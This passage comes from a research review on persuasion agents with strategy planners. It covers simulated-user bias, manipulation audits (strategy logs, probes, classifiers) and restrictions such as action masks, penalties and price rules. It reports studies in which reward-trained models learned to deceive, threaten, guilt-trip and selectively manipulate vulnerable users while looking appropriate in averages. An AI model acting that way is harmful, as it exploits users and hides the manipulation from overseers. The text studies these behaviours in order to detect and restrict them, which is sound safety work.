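But the seller lowers the price after every message, whether or not its label is inappropriate. The four messages with inappropriate labels brought reductions of $30, $20, $30 and $10, an average of $22.50. The two with ordinary labels, "Inform" and "Counter-noprice", brought $20 each. This conversation gives no evidence that threats worked much better than ordinary arguments. A buyer who just kept talking might have done as well.

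The labels are also a poor guide to which messages are manipulative. The first "threat" is a remark about the cost of moving unsold furniture, and the second is an ultimatum that many honest buyers would give. The most questionable messages may be the ones with harmless-sounding labels, where the buyer makes a claim about recent sales and states a limit. Nothing in the printed conversation supports the sales claim, and the limit could also be false, so the buyer may have deceived the seller.

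### Whether people would give in

Deng and colleagues checked that PPDPP's simulated users sounded natural and stayed in character, but not that they made decisions as people do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents who had come to a Chinese matchmaking service to find partners for their adult children. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment. Chen gave a language model the real conversation up to a certain point, had it write the customer's next message, and had another model classify both the real message and the simulated one.

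Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Only 21.9% of the real messages seemed to show the customer considering a purchase, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones. One real customer wrote "Busy" where the simulated customer asked about the price. The simulation was much closer to the real messages for customers who eventually bought.

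Chen also sorted messages by what the sales agent had just done:

| Agent's last move | Resisting (real → simulated) | Considering (real → simulated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral question | 10.6% → 2.4% | 3.5% → 4.7% |
| Sales pitch | 11.8% → 5.6% | 45.3% → 75.2% |
| Push to close the sale | 18.9% → 10.7% | 41.4% → 52.1% |

A pitch therefore looks far more effective in simulation than it is with real customers, and a planner that practised on these simulated customers would learn to pitch too much. Chen's conclusion that the simulation makes pressure in particular look better holds for the share of customers considering a purchase, but not for resistance, which was 8.2 percentage points too low after both a push to close and a neutral question. Simulated customers seem to resist too little in general.

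Telling the simulated customers that they could lose interest corrected the average, but it made the eventual buyers too resistant. The study covers a single service, and language models did the classifying. It also tests only the next message, so it doesn't show how such errors would build up over a conversation.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from customer service. In the study, 451 people took the customer's role in 165 airline and retail tasks that normally use a simulated customer. On an index of similarity to human users, people scored 92.7 and the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0. The simulators were too cooperative, so the service agent succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. However, the people were playing assigned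 roles, and the agent was helping rather than persuading them.

How easily a simulated user gives in also depends on the model and its settings. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested simulators on 220 cases in which an agent used one of 11 manipulative tactics, such as false urgency. On its robustness measure, where lower is better, Qwen3-32B scored 66.4 when it answered immediately and 12.3 when it reasoned first. DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.1. A planner might therefore learn to use false urgency against one simulated user and avoid it against another. A simulator that never gives in would also be unrealistic, because real people do fall for such tactics, and it could make a manipulative agent look harmless.

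Human conversations offer some evidence that guilt, one of these tactics, can backfire. Petrova and colleagues found that people donated in 32.7% of the PersuasionForGood conversations where the persuader used guilt, and in 56.0% of the others. The gap was about 23 points with each of three labelling models, but only 16 conversations were labelled as containing guilt by all three. Persuaders may also have turned to guilt because the other person was already refusing. The association weakened but remained after the researchers controlled for how positive and interested the other person seemed. Threats, pressure and urgency made up only 0.2% of the persuaders' turns, too few to show whether such tactics would work on people.

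A simulated user can also be harder to persuade than real people. *DiPS* persuaded the simulated version of Mary, an elderly resident, in none of three attempts, but persuaded the people who played Mary in seven of eight. In the same study, the agents succeeded with 77–84% of participants who behaved as their role suggested, and with 47–60% of those who made new demands or otherwise departed from it.

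Nobody seems to have replicated Huang and colleagues' experiment or repeated it with human partners. People have talked to GDP-Zero and TRIP, and rated GDP-Zero less manipulative than a version without search, but neither planner's action set included the added tactics.

### Deception that nobody put on a list

The planners in Huang and colleagues' experiment could threaten and deceive because the researchers had given them those options. Studies without a separate planner suggest that reward can produce such tactics even when researchers don't supply them as options. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. Although the models were instructed to stay truthful, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation.

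*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, so the manipulation could easily go undetected in an average over all conversations.

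Both studies also used simulated people, and their training changed the model that writes the text. Even if that model is frozen, reward can favour strategy labels that already tend to make it write something deceptive. For example, if simulated sellers lower their prices whenever a buyer mentions recent sales, real or invented, reward will make the planner choose "Inform" more often. The strategy log would then show a buyer giving more information, even if the sales were invented.

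## Using strategy records to detect manipulation

A strategy log would record only "Inform" for the buyer's false claim that similar sofas had recently sold for $430, so an auditor can't catch the lie without also reading the messages. But an auditor who has the messages can label the tactics directly, even for an agent that has no planner, which raises the question of what the log adds.

### Four uses of a log

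The simplest use of strategy records is to count acts. If emotional appeals rise from 10% of turns to 30% after a planner is retrained, someone should read those messages. Entropy and bias scores summarize such counts.

Auditors can also compare strategy counts across different kinds of user. Suppose a planner chooses an emotional appeal in 10% of turns with most users and in 60% of turns with the most vulnerable 2%. The overall rate is 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 60% = 11%, so the problem barely shows in the total.

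Third, an auditor can replay a stored conversation with one detail changed, running the planner on both versions. Suppose a seller's planner gives "insist on the price" a probability of 0.20, and this rises to 0.45 when the auditor adds a line in which the buyer mentions a sick child. Nothing else changed, so the added line caused the increase. Replay tests one decision at a time, because nobody knows how the real buyer would have answered a different message.

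Finally, auditors can check each label against its message to find messages that ignore the planned act, or that carry it out but add something else, such as an invented deadline.

An end-to-end model permits most of this once someone has labelled its messages:

| Use | Planner with a log | End-to-end model, labelled afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count tactics | Exact counts of planned acts | Estimated counts of tactics in the text |
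| Compare kinds of user | Yes | Yes, if labelling errors are similar for each group |
| Replay altered histories | One calculation per version, or more if the planner searches | Many replies per version, each of which needs a label |
| Check the label against the message | Yes | No, because the label comes from the message |

If a change to the history raises the rate of a tactic from 10% to 15%, an auditor using replay needs nearly 700 replies to each version for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A small planner like PPDPP's outputs both probabilities directly, so the auditor doesn't need to sample replies. For counting tactics, labels added afterwards may be more useful than the log, because they describe what the user actually read.

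### A planner that estimates personality

Comparison by type of user matters most when the planner itself takes the type of user into account. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, built such a planner for the PersuasionForGood task. Its input is

s_t = [h_t ; p_t]

where h_t is a list of 384 numbers that summarises the conversation and p_t is an 81-number estimate of the user's personality. A small network updates this estimate from the latest exchange at every turn. It learned from psychological surveys that the people in the dataset had filled in, which cover personality traits, moral views and values. Twenty-five of the survey measures are numerical scores, and seven are categories that take eight numbers each (25 + 7 × 8 = 81).

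The planner chooses among 27 strategies. The system then retrieves a suitable human sentence from the dataset, and a language model writes one only if nothing matches well enough. Like DialogXpert, the planner learns the value Q of each act, but with a safeguard against overestimates:

y = r + γ Q_target(s′, arg max_a′ Q_online(s′, a′))

One network (Q_online) picks the best next strategy, and an older copy of it (Q_target) estimates that strategy's value. This makes an estimate that is too high by chance in one network less likely to enter the target y.

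The reward has three parts:

r = 0.4 r_agree + 0.4 r_donate − 0.2 r_change

The three terms stand for agreement to donate, the amount, and changes of mind, such as agreeing and then not donating. The printed formula has r_change where it should have r_agree, but the text makes the meaning clear. If each term ranged from 0 to 1, the planner's reward would be 0.6 when a person agreed and gave half the maximum, and signs of a full change of mind would reduce it to 0.4.

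The penalty is relevant to manipulation because people who gave in to pressure may well back out later. But a planner gets the same reward whether it avoids the penalty by persuading people properly or by making it awkward to withdraw.

Zeng and colleagues trained the planner on 1,000 simulated conversations and tested each version on 240 more, with a language model as the donor. Versions with the personality estimate generally received higher total rewards for agreement and donations. The penalty reduced changes of mind and slightly increased donations.

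However, these tests involved no people, and small networks predicted even the rewards from the text. When the researchers checked these networks on human conversations, the predictions explained 15.5% of the variation in donations, 6.3% in changes of mind and 1.5% in agreement. The last figure was not significantly above zero, although agreement makes up 40% of the reward. The simulated donor was also unreliable. In the paper's sample conversation, the fundraiser asks how much the donor would like to give, and the donor answers with another question, "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you today?"

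The study is therefore weak evidence that estimating personality makes an agent more persuasive, but its design would suit an audit well. Because personality is a separate input, an auditor can keep the conversation fixed and change only p_t. If raising the anxiety score switches the planner from a logical appeal to an emotional one, the planner treats anxious people differently. We don't know whether it does this, because Zeng and colleagues report total rewards, not how often the planner used each strategy with each kind of person. They argue that their system avoids manipulation because it infers personality from the dialogue instead of relying on fixed stereotypes, but a more accurate picture of someone's weaknesses also makes them easier to exploit.

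### Tailoring and exploiting a weakness

Treating people differently is not wrong in itself. A fundraiser who shows a sceptic the charity's accounts and tells a teacher about its schools is tailoring the message by giving each person a relevant reason. But using guilt on someone because they find it hard to say no exploits a weakness. In the account Akbulut and colleagues use, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. An auditor who finds that anxious users get more emotional appeals therefore has to read the messages and judge whether they give those users better reasons or exploit their anxiety.

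*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* tested whether models without a separate planner exploit their target's weaknesses. OpenAI's o1 model generated persuasion tasks from the researchers' guidelines, and human annotators discarded the implausible ones, leaving 472 harmful tasks, such as financial scams, and 100 ethically neutral ones. Eight models played the persuader, and GPT-4o played the target. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated the use of 15 unethical tactics from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), and people who checked its ratings found 92.6% of them accurate.

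For four of the models, the researchers ran the tasks both with and without telling the persuader about the target's weaknesses. This comparison is close to replaying an altered history, and it needs no planner. On the neutral tasks, the information raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for manipulative emotional appeals from 1.29 to 1.77 and its score for guilt-tripping from 0.70 to 1.28. Llama 3.1 8B's score for emotional appeals also rose, from 0.47 to 1.07. When GPT-4o knew the target's profile in harmful tasks, it scored 1.80 on such appeals with emotionally sensitive targets and 1.12 with resilient ones.

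Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the harmful tasks but was among the models that used unethical tactics most in the tasks they accepted, so a test of refusals alone would have misrepresented its conduct. The comparison between models is rough because each model's score covers only the tasks it accepted, and Claude was both one of the models tested and the judge. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

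### Reading tactics from a model's internals

Another way to find tactics without a log is to train a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. These numbers are called activations. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes of the form

f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations and W and b are the probe's weights. The expression Wh + b gives one score for each category, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores for a logical, emotional and credibility appeal were 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%.

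The researchers trained separate probes for the persuader's strategy, the other person's personality and whether the persuasion succeeded, using about 100 examples per category written by GPT-4o. The activations came from Llama 3.2 3B as it processed conversations from other sources, so the probes show how one model represents the text, not what the persuader intended.

In PersuasionForGood, the success probe worked best around the middle of the conversation, where people usually say whether they will donate. In conversations between AI models, it worked best in the last one or two turns. The probe also made some obvious mistakes. In one conversation, the donor refused, but the probe's estimated probability of success then rose as the two exchanged pleasantries and said goodbye.

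The strategy probe is harder to evaluate. When GPT-4 and a human annotator labelled the same strategies, their agreement was only 0.33 after correcting for chance. Jaipersaud and colleagues therefore used another model, GPT-4.1 Nano, as the reference. In most turns, the probe's mix of strategies was closer to the reference than prompted Llama's was, but this doesn't show that either set of labels was right. No method was consistently best at estimating personality, which is a reason to doubt how well any planner can do so from a short chat.

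The main advantage of probes is speed. If the activations already exist, a probe adds almost no computation and can check every turn, or even every token. An outside auditor can run a separate open model over the transcripts, as the researchers did, but needs the developer's help to probe the agent's own model.

### Codes and checks based on the conversation

In their therapy study (August 2026), Baldo and colleagues first defined the codes with clinicians. Five psychologists who had not helped design the codes then independently labelled 868 therapist turns from 19 human sessions, along with 18 sessions led by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They labelled each turn by what it does rather than by its grammatical form, so a question that tests a rigid belief counts as a challenge.

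A turn can have several labels, so the researchers gave credit for partial overlap. The distance between two sets of labels A and B is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. If one psychologist marks a turn as a question and another marks it as a question and a reflection, the distance is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Agreement is then

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the average distance observed and D_e is the distance expected by chance. For the human sessions, α averaged 0.63 between pairs of psychologists.

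A language model labelled the same turns five times, and the most common label was used. Its average agreement with the psychologists was 0.64, so software can apply these codes about as consistently as experts do. This made it practical to label the many sessions in the study's comparison of models and human therapists. But the model did worse on the codes that the experts also applied less consistently. Its agreement with them was 0.76 for questions, 0.47 for challenges and 0.33 for supporting change. The codes describe what therapists do and were not designed to detect manipulation.

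*IB-RL*, an August 2026 paper on an agent that asks people to add a business contact on WeChat, describes a check that doesn't depend on tactic labels. After each call, an auditor judges the conversation using the agent's rules and the facts the agent had. With those facts, it could catch an invented sale price or guarantee that wouldn't show up in a strategy log. Two people also judged whether the user had really consented in 200 simulated conversations. They agreed on 88% of them (0.76 after correcting for chance), so consent is evidently easier to recognise than most tactics.

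### A tactic for each turn and a hidden goal

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a tactic changed a real person's mind, which none of the studies above did. In its experiment, 1,035 people from the US and UK each chose an everyday question on a topic such as money, health or relationships and discussed it with GPT-4o for 5–10 exchanges. They rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

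Some assistants had a hidden harmful goal, such as encouraging emotional dependence, overwork or unnecessary spending. Others had a hidden prosocial goal, such as encouraging rest or cheaper options, and a control group had neutral assistants. Half of the assistants in each group also received the participant's personal profile.

Before every turn, the software randomly drew three tactics for the assistants with hidden goals: one that worked on emotions (such as guilt or flattery), one on attention (such as scarcity) and one on social norms (such as an appeal to authority). The model could use one of them or none, and had to name its choice along with the message. The named choices formed a strategy log, but the same model chose the tactic and wrote the text.

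The table shows the average change in belief, with positive numbers for movement towards the hidden goal:

| Hidden goal | Without profile | With profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Prosocial | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| None | 3.5 | −0.5 |

Harmful goals shifted people's views by about 10 points, prosocial goals had no clear effect, and the profile made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that many people already agreed with the prosocial statements, so their views could not shift much further. If so, harmful persuasion is not necessarily more effective in general.

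The harmful and prosocial assistants had the same menu of tactics and the same instructions apart from the goal. A count of tactics might therefore look similar for both, so auditors also need a record of the goal the developer gave the agent. The experiment can't show that the tactics caused the change, because every assistant with a hidden goal also had the tactics. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a hidden goal alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological tactics.

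They also asked four language models to predict each person's final belief from the conversation and the starting belief. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so even the best model, GPT-4o, accounted for only about 21% of the variation. Its predictions were off by 14.3 points on average. People's beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points in one direction or the other, so predicting no change for everyone would have been only slightly worse. Adding demographic and personality data made little difference.

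The results of earlier methods for detecting manipulation, including one based on Jaipersaud and colleagues' work, did not correlate well with the changes in belief. This agrees with Akbulut and colleagues' finding on the frequency of manipulative cues. They call the use of manipulation a "process harm" and its results an "outcome harm", and measure the two separately. A strategy log could provide evidence of process harm, but auditors would have to survey users or track their later choices to measure outcome harm.

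### When most flags are false

Suppose a planner has chosen only permitted labels in 1,000 turns, but 50 of the messages contain pressure. An auditor runs a classifier that flags 80% of the messages with pressure (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the others (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No pressure | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
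| Total | 87.5 | 912.5 | 1,000 |

The classifier flags about 88 messages, of which only 40 (46%) contain pressure. Punishing a developer because of one flag would therefore be unfair, but a reviewer who reads the 88 messages finds 40 of the 50 real cases while reading less than a tenth of all messages. If only 10 messages contained pressure, the classifier would flag about 58, and only 8 of those (14%) would contain pressure.

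Even with so many false alarms, the auditor can estimate the overall rate of pressure:

(flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) = (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05

This recovers the true 5%, but it depends on the classifier being as accurate on these conversations as it was in testing.

Reviewers can use the log to decide which flags to check first. Suppose 200 of the turns have the label "emotion appeal" and contain 40 of the 50 cases of pressure. Among these turns, the classifier flags 32 real cases and 8 false ones, so 80% of the flags are right. In the other 800 turns, it flags 8 real cases and about 40 false ones, so only 17% are right. A reviewer with little time should start with the emotional appeals, but one who stopped there would miss pressure under labels such as "Inform".

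### Ambiguous labels

"Emotion appeal" is a useful warning but a poor verdict, because it covers both a true story about a child and an attempt to make someone feel guilty. A finer set of labels could separate them. Shen and colleagues' list has guilt, fear, shame, flattery, hope and pity as separate tactics. The difficulty is that people often disagree about which tactic a message uses:

| Study | What the labels describe | Who labelled | Agreement beyond chance |
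| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jaipersaud and colleagues | Three kinds of appeal | GPT-4 and one person | 0.33 |
| Shen and colleagues | Manipulation tactics in 98 turns | Two people | 0.47 |
| Baldo and colleagues | Ten therapeutic moves | Five psychologists | 0.63 |
| *IB-RL* | Consent in 200 conversations | Two people | 0.76 |

The studies used different measures and material, so small differences between their results mean little. Jaipersaud and colleagues used only three categories and had the lowest agreement, which suggests that a short list does not guarantee clear labels. Good definitions and trained annotators may matter more. Very broad definitions also make flags useless. For example, the audit of unprompted persuasion found a technique in nearly every turn.

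### Manipulation across several turns

Some manipulation can't be detected from any single message. Suppose the television seller asks when the buyer needs the set, and the buyer says by Saturday. The seller offers to hold it until Friday, so the buyer cancels an appointment to see another television. On Friday the seller raises the price by $40. The log contains a question, an offer and a counter-offer, all permitted. A classifier that reads one message at a time would probably flag none of them, even if the seller had planned from the start to leave the buyer with no alternative.

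To catch this, an auditor can search the log for sequences such as a question about deadlines followed by a late price rise, then replay those conversations with the deadline removed. If the planner no longer raises its price, the deadline was probably the reason for the rise. An auditor can also judge whole conversations. In Shen and colleagues' study, two annotators agreed much more on how far an assistant had pursued a hidden goal (0.80) than on which tactic a turn used (0.47), although they rated only 17 conversations for the goal. An auditor may also need the history of the planner's intentions. Cicero, for example, sent messages that were accurate until its plan changed.

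*CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) scored complete four-turn conversations with 13 models on 15 kinds of manipulation, each from 0 to 10. One kind, "feint and bait", in which the model seems to concede something to lower the user's guard, was rare, but each extra point was associated with a drop of 0.12 in the simulated user's independence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Flattering feedback was far more common but was associated with a drop of only 0.03 per point. An auditor who counts tactics without weighing their effects could therefore focus on the wrong ones. These figures come from averages over groups of conversations, and GPT-4o both played the user and judged the results, so they may not hold for people. The judge also saw the models' private reasoning, which an outside auditor might not have.

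### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have directly compared audits of the same agent with and without its strategy log. Baldo and colleagues compared models with and without explicit moves, but they measured how the models behaved, not how easily an auditor could find a problem.

Researchers could test without much difficulty whether the strategy log helps auditors detect manipulation. They could plant known lies and pressure tactics in a set of conversations, then give one group of auditors only the messages and another group the messages and the log. If both groups had equal time, the one that found more of the planted cases with fewer false accusations would have the better method. Many of the planted cases should have harmless labels in the log, such as "Inform", because auditors with the log could miss more manipulation if they skim every message with such a label.

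## Restricting which strategies a planner may use

An audit finds a manipulative message only after someone has received it, but developers can also intervene earlier. They can delete an act from the planner's list, mask it in some situations, penalise it during training, set details such as prices by rule, or check each message before the agent sends it.

### Deleting an act

Deleting an act from the planner's options makes sense when that act is never acceptable in the agent's job. For example, Yu and colleagues ruled out personal stories for their charity chatbot.

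If the planner is a small network with one output per act, the developer can rule out an act by removing its output. If the planner is a language model that reads the list of acts in its prompt, deleting an act from the list only makes it unlikely, since the model can still write the act's name. Software then has to check each answer against the list and reject any act that isn't on it.

Deleting an act removes it from every conversation, which is often too restrictive. For example, a seller can honestly mention a Saturday deadline only if the sale ends then. To allow an act in some situations and forbid it in others, developers need an action mask.

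### How an action mask works

Williams, Asadi and Zweig (2017), in *Hybrid Code Networks*, combined a neural network that chooses a dialogue system's next action with ordinary software that limits the choice. At each turn, the network gives every action a probability. The software gives every action a 1 if it is allowed at that moment and a 0 if it isn't. The system multiplies the two numbers and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

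p′(a | s) = m(a, s) p(a | s) / Σ_b m(b, s) p(b | s)

Here p(a | s) is the network's probability for action a in situation s, m(a, s) is the 1 or 0, and the sum runs over all actions.

Suppose a charity agent's planner gives a credibility appeal 0.3, an emotion appeal 0.2 and shaming 0.5, and the mask forbids shaming. The two permitted acts add up to 0.5, so the credibility appeal gets 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, the emotion appeal gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and shaming gets 0. Training can't undo this, because the software applies the mask after the network has produced its probabilities. (If the mask forbids everything, the formula divides by zero, so developers should always leave one harmless act available, such as ending the conversation.)

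Williams and colleagues wanted to prevent impossible or premature actions, not unethical ones. Their examples include a banking system that must not retrieve account information before the customer logs in, and a phone dialler that can't place a call before it has found a number. The mask also helped the dialler learn faster, as Williams had found in a 2008 paper. On restaurant conversations with real users, accuracy was similar with the mask (53.1% of turns correct) and without it (54.0%).

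Software can easily check conditions like these. In two customer-support tasks, where any question could follow any other, the researchers saw no obvious rule and used no mask. A rule against emotional appeals to grieving people would be harder to check because the software would have to recognise grief, and the mask would not protect anyone whose grief the software missed.

Masking an action also gave a stronger guarantee in the 2017 system than it does in recent planners. The 2017 system's actions were sentence templates, such as "<city>, right?", and software filled in the blank, so masking an action kept that sentence from reaching the user. When a language model writes the message, the mask blocks only the instruction to the model, which could still write a similar sentence.

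### Masking during training

Adding a mask to a finished planner may lead to poor choices. Suppose a buyer's planner can ask the seller a question and then make either a threat worth 0.9 or an honest argument worth 0.3. With a penalty of 0.1 per turn and a discount factor of 0.9, the question is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.71 if threats are allowed, but only −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.17 if they aren't. An immediate counter-offer is worth 0.4, so if the mask blocks threats but the planner still values the question at 0.71, it will ask the question when the counter-offer would be better.

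If a planner is trained with threats allowed and a mask forbids them only afterwards, it can ask a question to prepare for a threat it can no longer make, when a counter-offer would have been better. Applying the mask during training lets the planner learn that the question has a lower value without the threat. For the same reason, a planner that searches ahead has to apply the mask at every simulated turn.

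### Penalising an act instead

A penalty leaves the act available but makes it less profitable:

r′ = r − λ f(a)

where r is the ordinary reward, f(a) is 1 for a discouraged act and 0 for any other, and λ is the size of the penalty.

The television buyer's reward for a deal is the share it wins of the $83 between the two sides' targets. If the penalty λ is 0.2 per threat, each threat must lower the price by more than $16.60 (0.2 × $83) to be worthwhile. A threat that lowers the price by $20 adds 20/83, or about 0.24, so it still increases the reward after the penalty. Raising λ to 0.3 would deter that threat but not one that saves $30. A penalty larger than any possible gain would make every threat unprofitable. Even then, a planner that picks acts at random according to their probabilities might occasionally choose a threat, because training pushes the probability of threats towards zero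 but doesn't necessarily reach it.

Penalties are more flexible than masks, though. They can vary with the severity of a tactic and depend on the finished message or on what the user does later. For instance, Zeng and colleagues' planner loses reward when a donor agrees and then backs out. No mask could do this, because the outcome isn't known when the planner chooses a strategy.

### Fixing prices and facts by rule

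Some labels include details, and a developer can restrict these separately from the act. He and colleagues' hybrid negotiator set its price by a written rule. Dao and Liao (2025), in *One Planner To Guide Them All!*, let a buyer's planner choose one of five price levels, and a formula converts the level into dollars:

price = p_buyer + b (p_seller − p_buyer) / 5

where p_buyer and p_seller are the two sides' target prices and b is a whole number from 0 to 4. For the television, the possible offers are $192, $208.60, $225.20, $241.80 and $258.40. Whatever the planner learns, it can't choose to pay more than $258.40. The language model receives the exact figure in its instruction, and software can easily check whether the same figure appears in the message.

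Developers could treat factual claims similarly. A seller's planner could choose its argument from a list of verified facts, such as the television's age and its new lamp, and pass the chosen fact to the language model with the act. Any invented guarantee would then have to come from the language model. Software can't detect an invented guarantee by comparing two numbers, as it can with a wrong price.

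### Checking the finished message

Checking the generated text can catch tactics that the planner did not select. If a message fails the check, the system can use the language model to generate another or pass the conversation to a person.

How well this works depends on the classifier. The one in the earlier audit example missed 10 of the 50 messages with pressure. If it blocked every message it flagged, the share of messages reaching the user that contain pressure would fall from 5% to about 1.1%. It would also block one harmless message in 20.

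The classifier's accuracy could fall if the planner trains with the check in place. Strategy labels that tend to produce pressure the classifier misses would earn more reward than labels whose messages it blocks, so the planner would learn to prefer them. Developers should measure the classifier's accuracy again after training.

### A framework with 31 strategies

In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (February 2026), Nozue, Nakano and colleagues argue that naming strategies explicitly makes "future policy-based safety filters" possible. Their framework expands PersuasionForGood's ten persuasion strategies to 31, drawing on social psychology, behavioural economics and communication theory. The additions include scarcity, time pressure and "door in the face" (making a large request first so that a smaller one seems reasonable).

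The agent has no separate planner. A single prompt tells GPT-4o to interpret the conversation, pick a strategy from the list and write the reply. The researchers tested it on 300 cases from PersuasionForGood, with GPT-4o also playing the donor. A conversation succeeded if a smaller model judged, in most of ten tries, that the donor now intended to give:

| Agent | Success with all donors | Success with donors who began as firm refusers |
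| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompting | 55.3% | 8.1% |
| Ten original strategies | 76.0% | 33.9% |
| 31 strategies with descriptions | 83.3% | 50.0% |

Human annotators read the conversations but did not take part in them. They found the agent with 31 strategies more persuasive than the one with ten in 72.5% of comparisons and less persuasive in 18.7%, though their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.375.

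Nozue and colleagues call the success with reluctant donors a cause for concern. They also concede that emotional appeals and time pressure can cause anxiety or stress. For future versions, they propose three safeguards:

- a base model with extensive safety training
- a detector that would reject emotional appeals or time pressure when these are too stressful or aimed at vulnerable people
- a person who approves every message in sensitive uses

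The agent already ran on a safety-trained model, but the researchers did not build the detector or the approval step. With their design, a simple software filter could read the strategy that GPT-4o names and discard the reply if a rule forbids that strategy. The software couldn't apply a mask as Williams and colleagues did, because the prompt makes GPT-4o name one strategy rather than give a probability for each.

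Nozue and colleagues' agent with 31 strategies used time pressure in only 1.6% of its messages, so banning it would probably lose the agent few donations. The agent used emotional appeals in 24.7% of its messages, so banning them would force a different choice in about a quarter of its turns. Nozue and colleagues did not test the agent with either strategy removed.

### Safeguards in an insurance agent

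*PersuaRL* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that persuades people to buy motor insurance. Four small models, called experts, analyse the conversation. One names a persuasion strategy, and the others identify the customer's intent, the customer's mood and the important insurance terms. At each turn, a selector chooses which experts to use, and a language model writes the reply using their outputs.

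The September 2026 paper describes a mask and several penalties, but none of them restricts persuasion. The mask is a four-item list of 1s and 0s that records which experts the selector consulted. The penalties discourage the selector from consulting many experts, repeating the same combination or overusing one expert. A language model's rating of the reply's persuasiveness, engagement and negotiation quality has the largest weight in the reward, at 35%.

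The safeguards are an ethical commitment and some checks on the training data. Kirti and colleagues write that the agent should support decisions without coercive or repetitive pressure. Insurance experts checked the 50 conversations used as models for the rest of the dataset, and human annotators reviewed the conversations GPT-4o then generated. These checks should reduce the number of bad examples the agent learns from, but they don't stop the deployed agent from sending a bad message. In one sample reply, the agent tells a Tesla owner that the car and the owner's loved ones will be "fully shielded", which overstates what any insurance policy can do.

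A strategy filter would also be harder to add here than to Nozue and colleagues' agent, because the selector can skip the expert that labels the strategy. The filter then has no label to block, but the language model still writes a persuasive reply because the researchers fine-tuned it on persuasive conversations.

### Changing the planner's goals at run time

Developers normally have to retrain a planner to change a penalty or any other part of its reward. Dao and Liao's planner, PADPP (preference adaptive dialogue policy planner), takes the importance of each objective as an input instead. In bargaining it has three objectives: a low price, a fair price (one close to the midpoint between the two targets) and reaching a deal. The total reward is

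r_w = w₁ r₁ + w₂ r₂ + w₃ r₃

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the three objectives, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. The planner trains with randomly chosen weights. For each act, it learns to estimate the future reward for every objective separately, then picks the act with the highest weighted sum.

Suppose insisting on a price promises 0.9 for price, 0.1 for fairness and 0.1 for a deal, and a compromise promises 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. If price has all the weight, the planner insists, because 0.9 is more than 0.5. If all three weights are equal, insisting scores 0.37 and the compromise scores 0.47, so the planner compromises. (In PADPP the estimates also depend on the weights, since the weights affect what the planner will do later.)

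Learning to handle every possible set of weights takes many practice conversations, so PADPP speeds up training by reusing what it learned from earlier weights. When it trains on a new set, it searches its earlier estimates for the act that would do best under the new weights and uses the estimate for that act as an additional training target.

In tests with a simulated seller, changing the weights had a large effect on how often PADPP closed a deal. It closed 8.5% of negotiations when only the price counted, 28.1% when only fairness counted and 48.9% when only reaching a deal counted. PPDPP closed 18.3%, 20.1% and 25.6% in the same three settings. PADPP needed one training run of under four hours, whereas the researchers retrained PPDPP for each setting, which took about ten hours in total.

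User welfare could in principle be one of the objectives. Dao and Liao use a similar-sounding objective, "user sentiment", in a second task, where the agent recommends films, songs and restaurants. The other objective in that task is how often the agent makes recommendations. But a classifier scores sentiment by how positive the user's reply sounds, so the score may be high when the user has just believed a flattering lie.

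A real welfare objective would need a better measure. Developers could ask people a week later whether they still agreed with their decision, but a simulated user can't meaningfully answer that question. It may be more practical to test whether the user ends the conversation with true beliefs about the product, because a simulation can include a list of facts to check them against.

Even with a good measure of welfare, the planner would trade welfare against its other goals. Suppose shaming raises the reward for success by 0.3 and lowers the reward for welfare by 0.6. If success has weight w and welfare has weight 1 − w, the planner prefers shaming when 0.3w > 0.6(1 − w), or w > 2/3. An operator who moved w from 0.6 to 0.7 would make the planner prefer shaming without retraining it. Adjustable weights are therefore useful for choosing among acceptable acts, but a developer who wants to rule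 out shaming still needs a mask.

### Substitutes for a forbidden act

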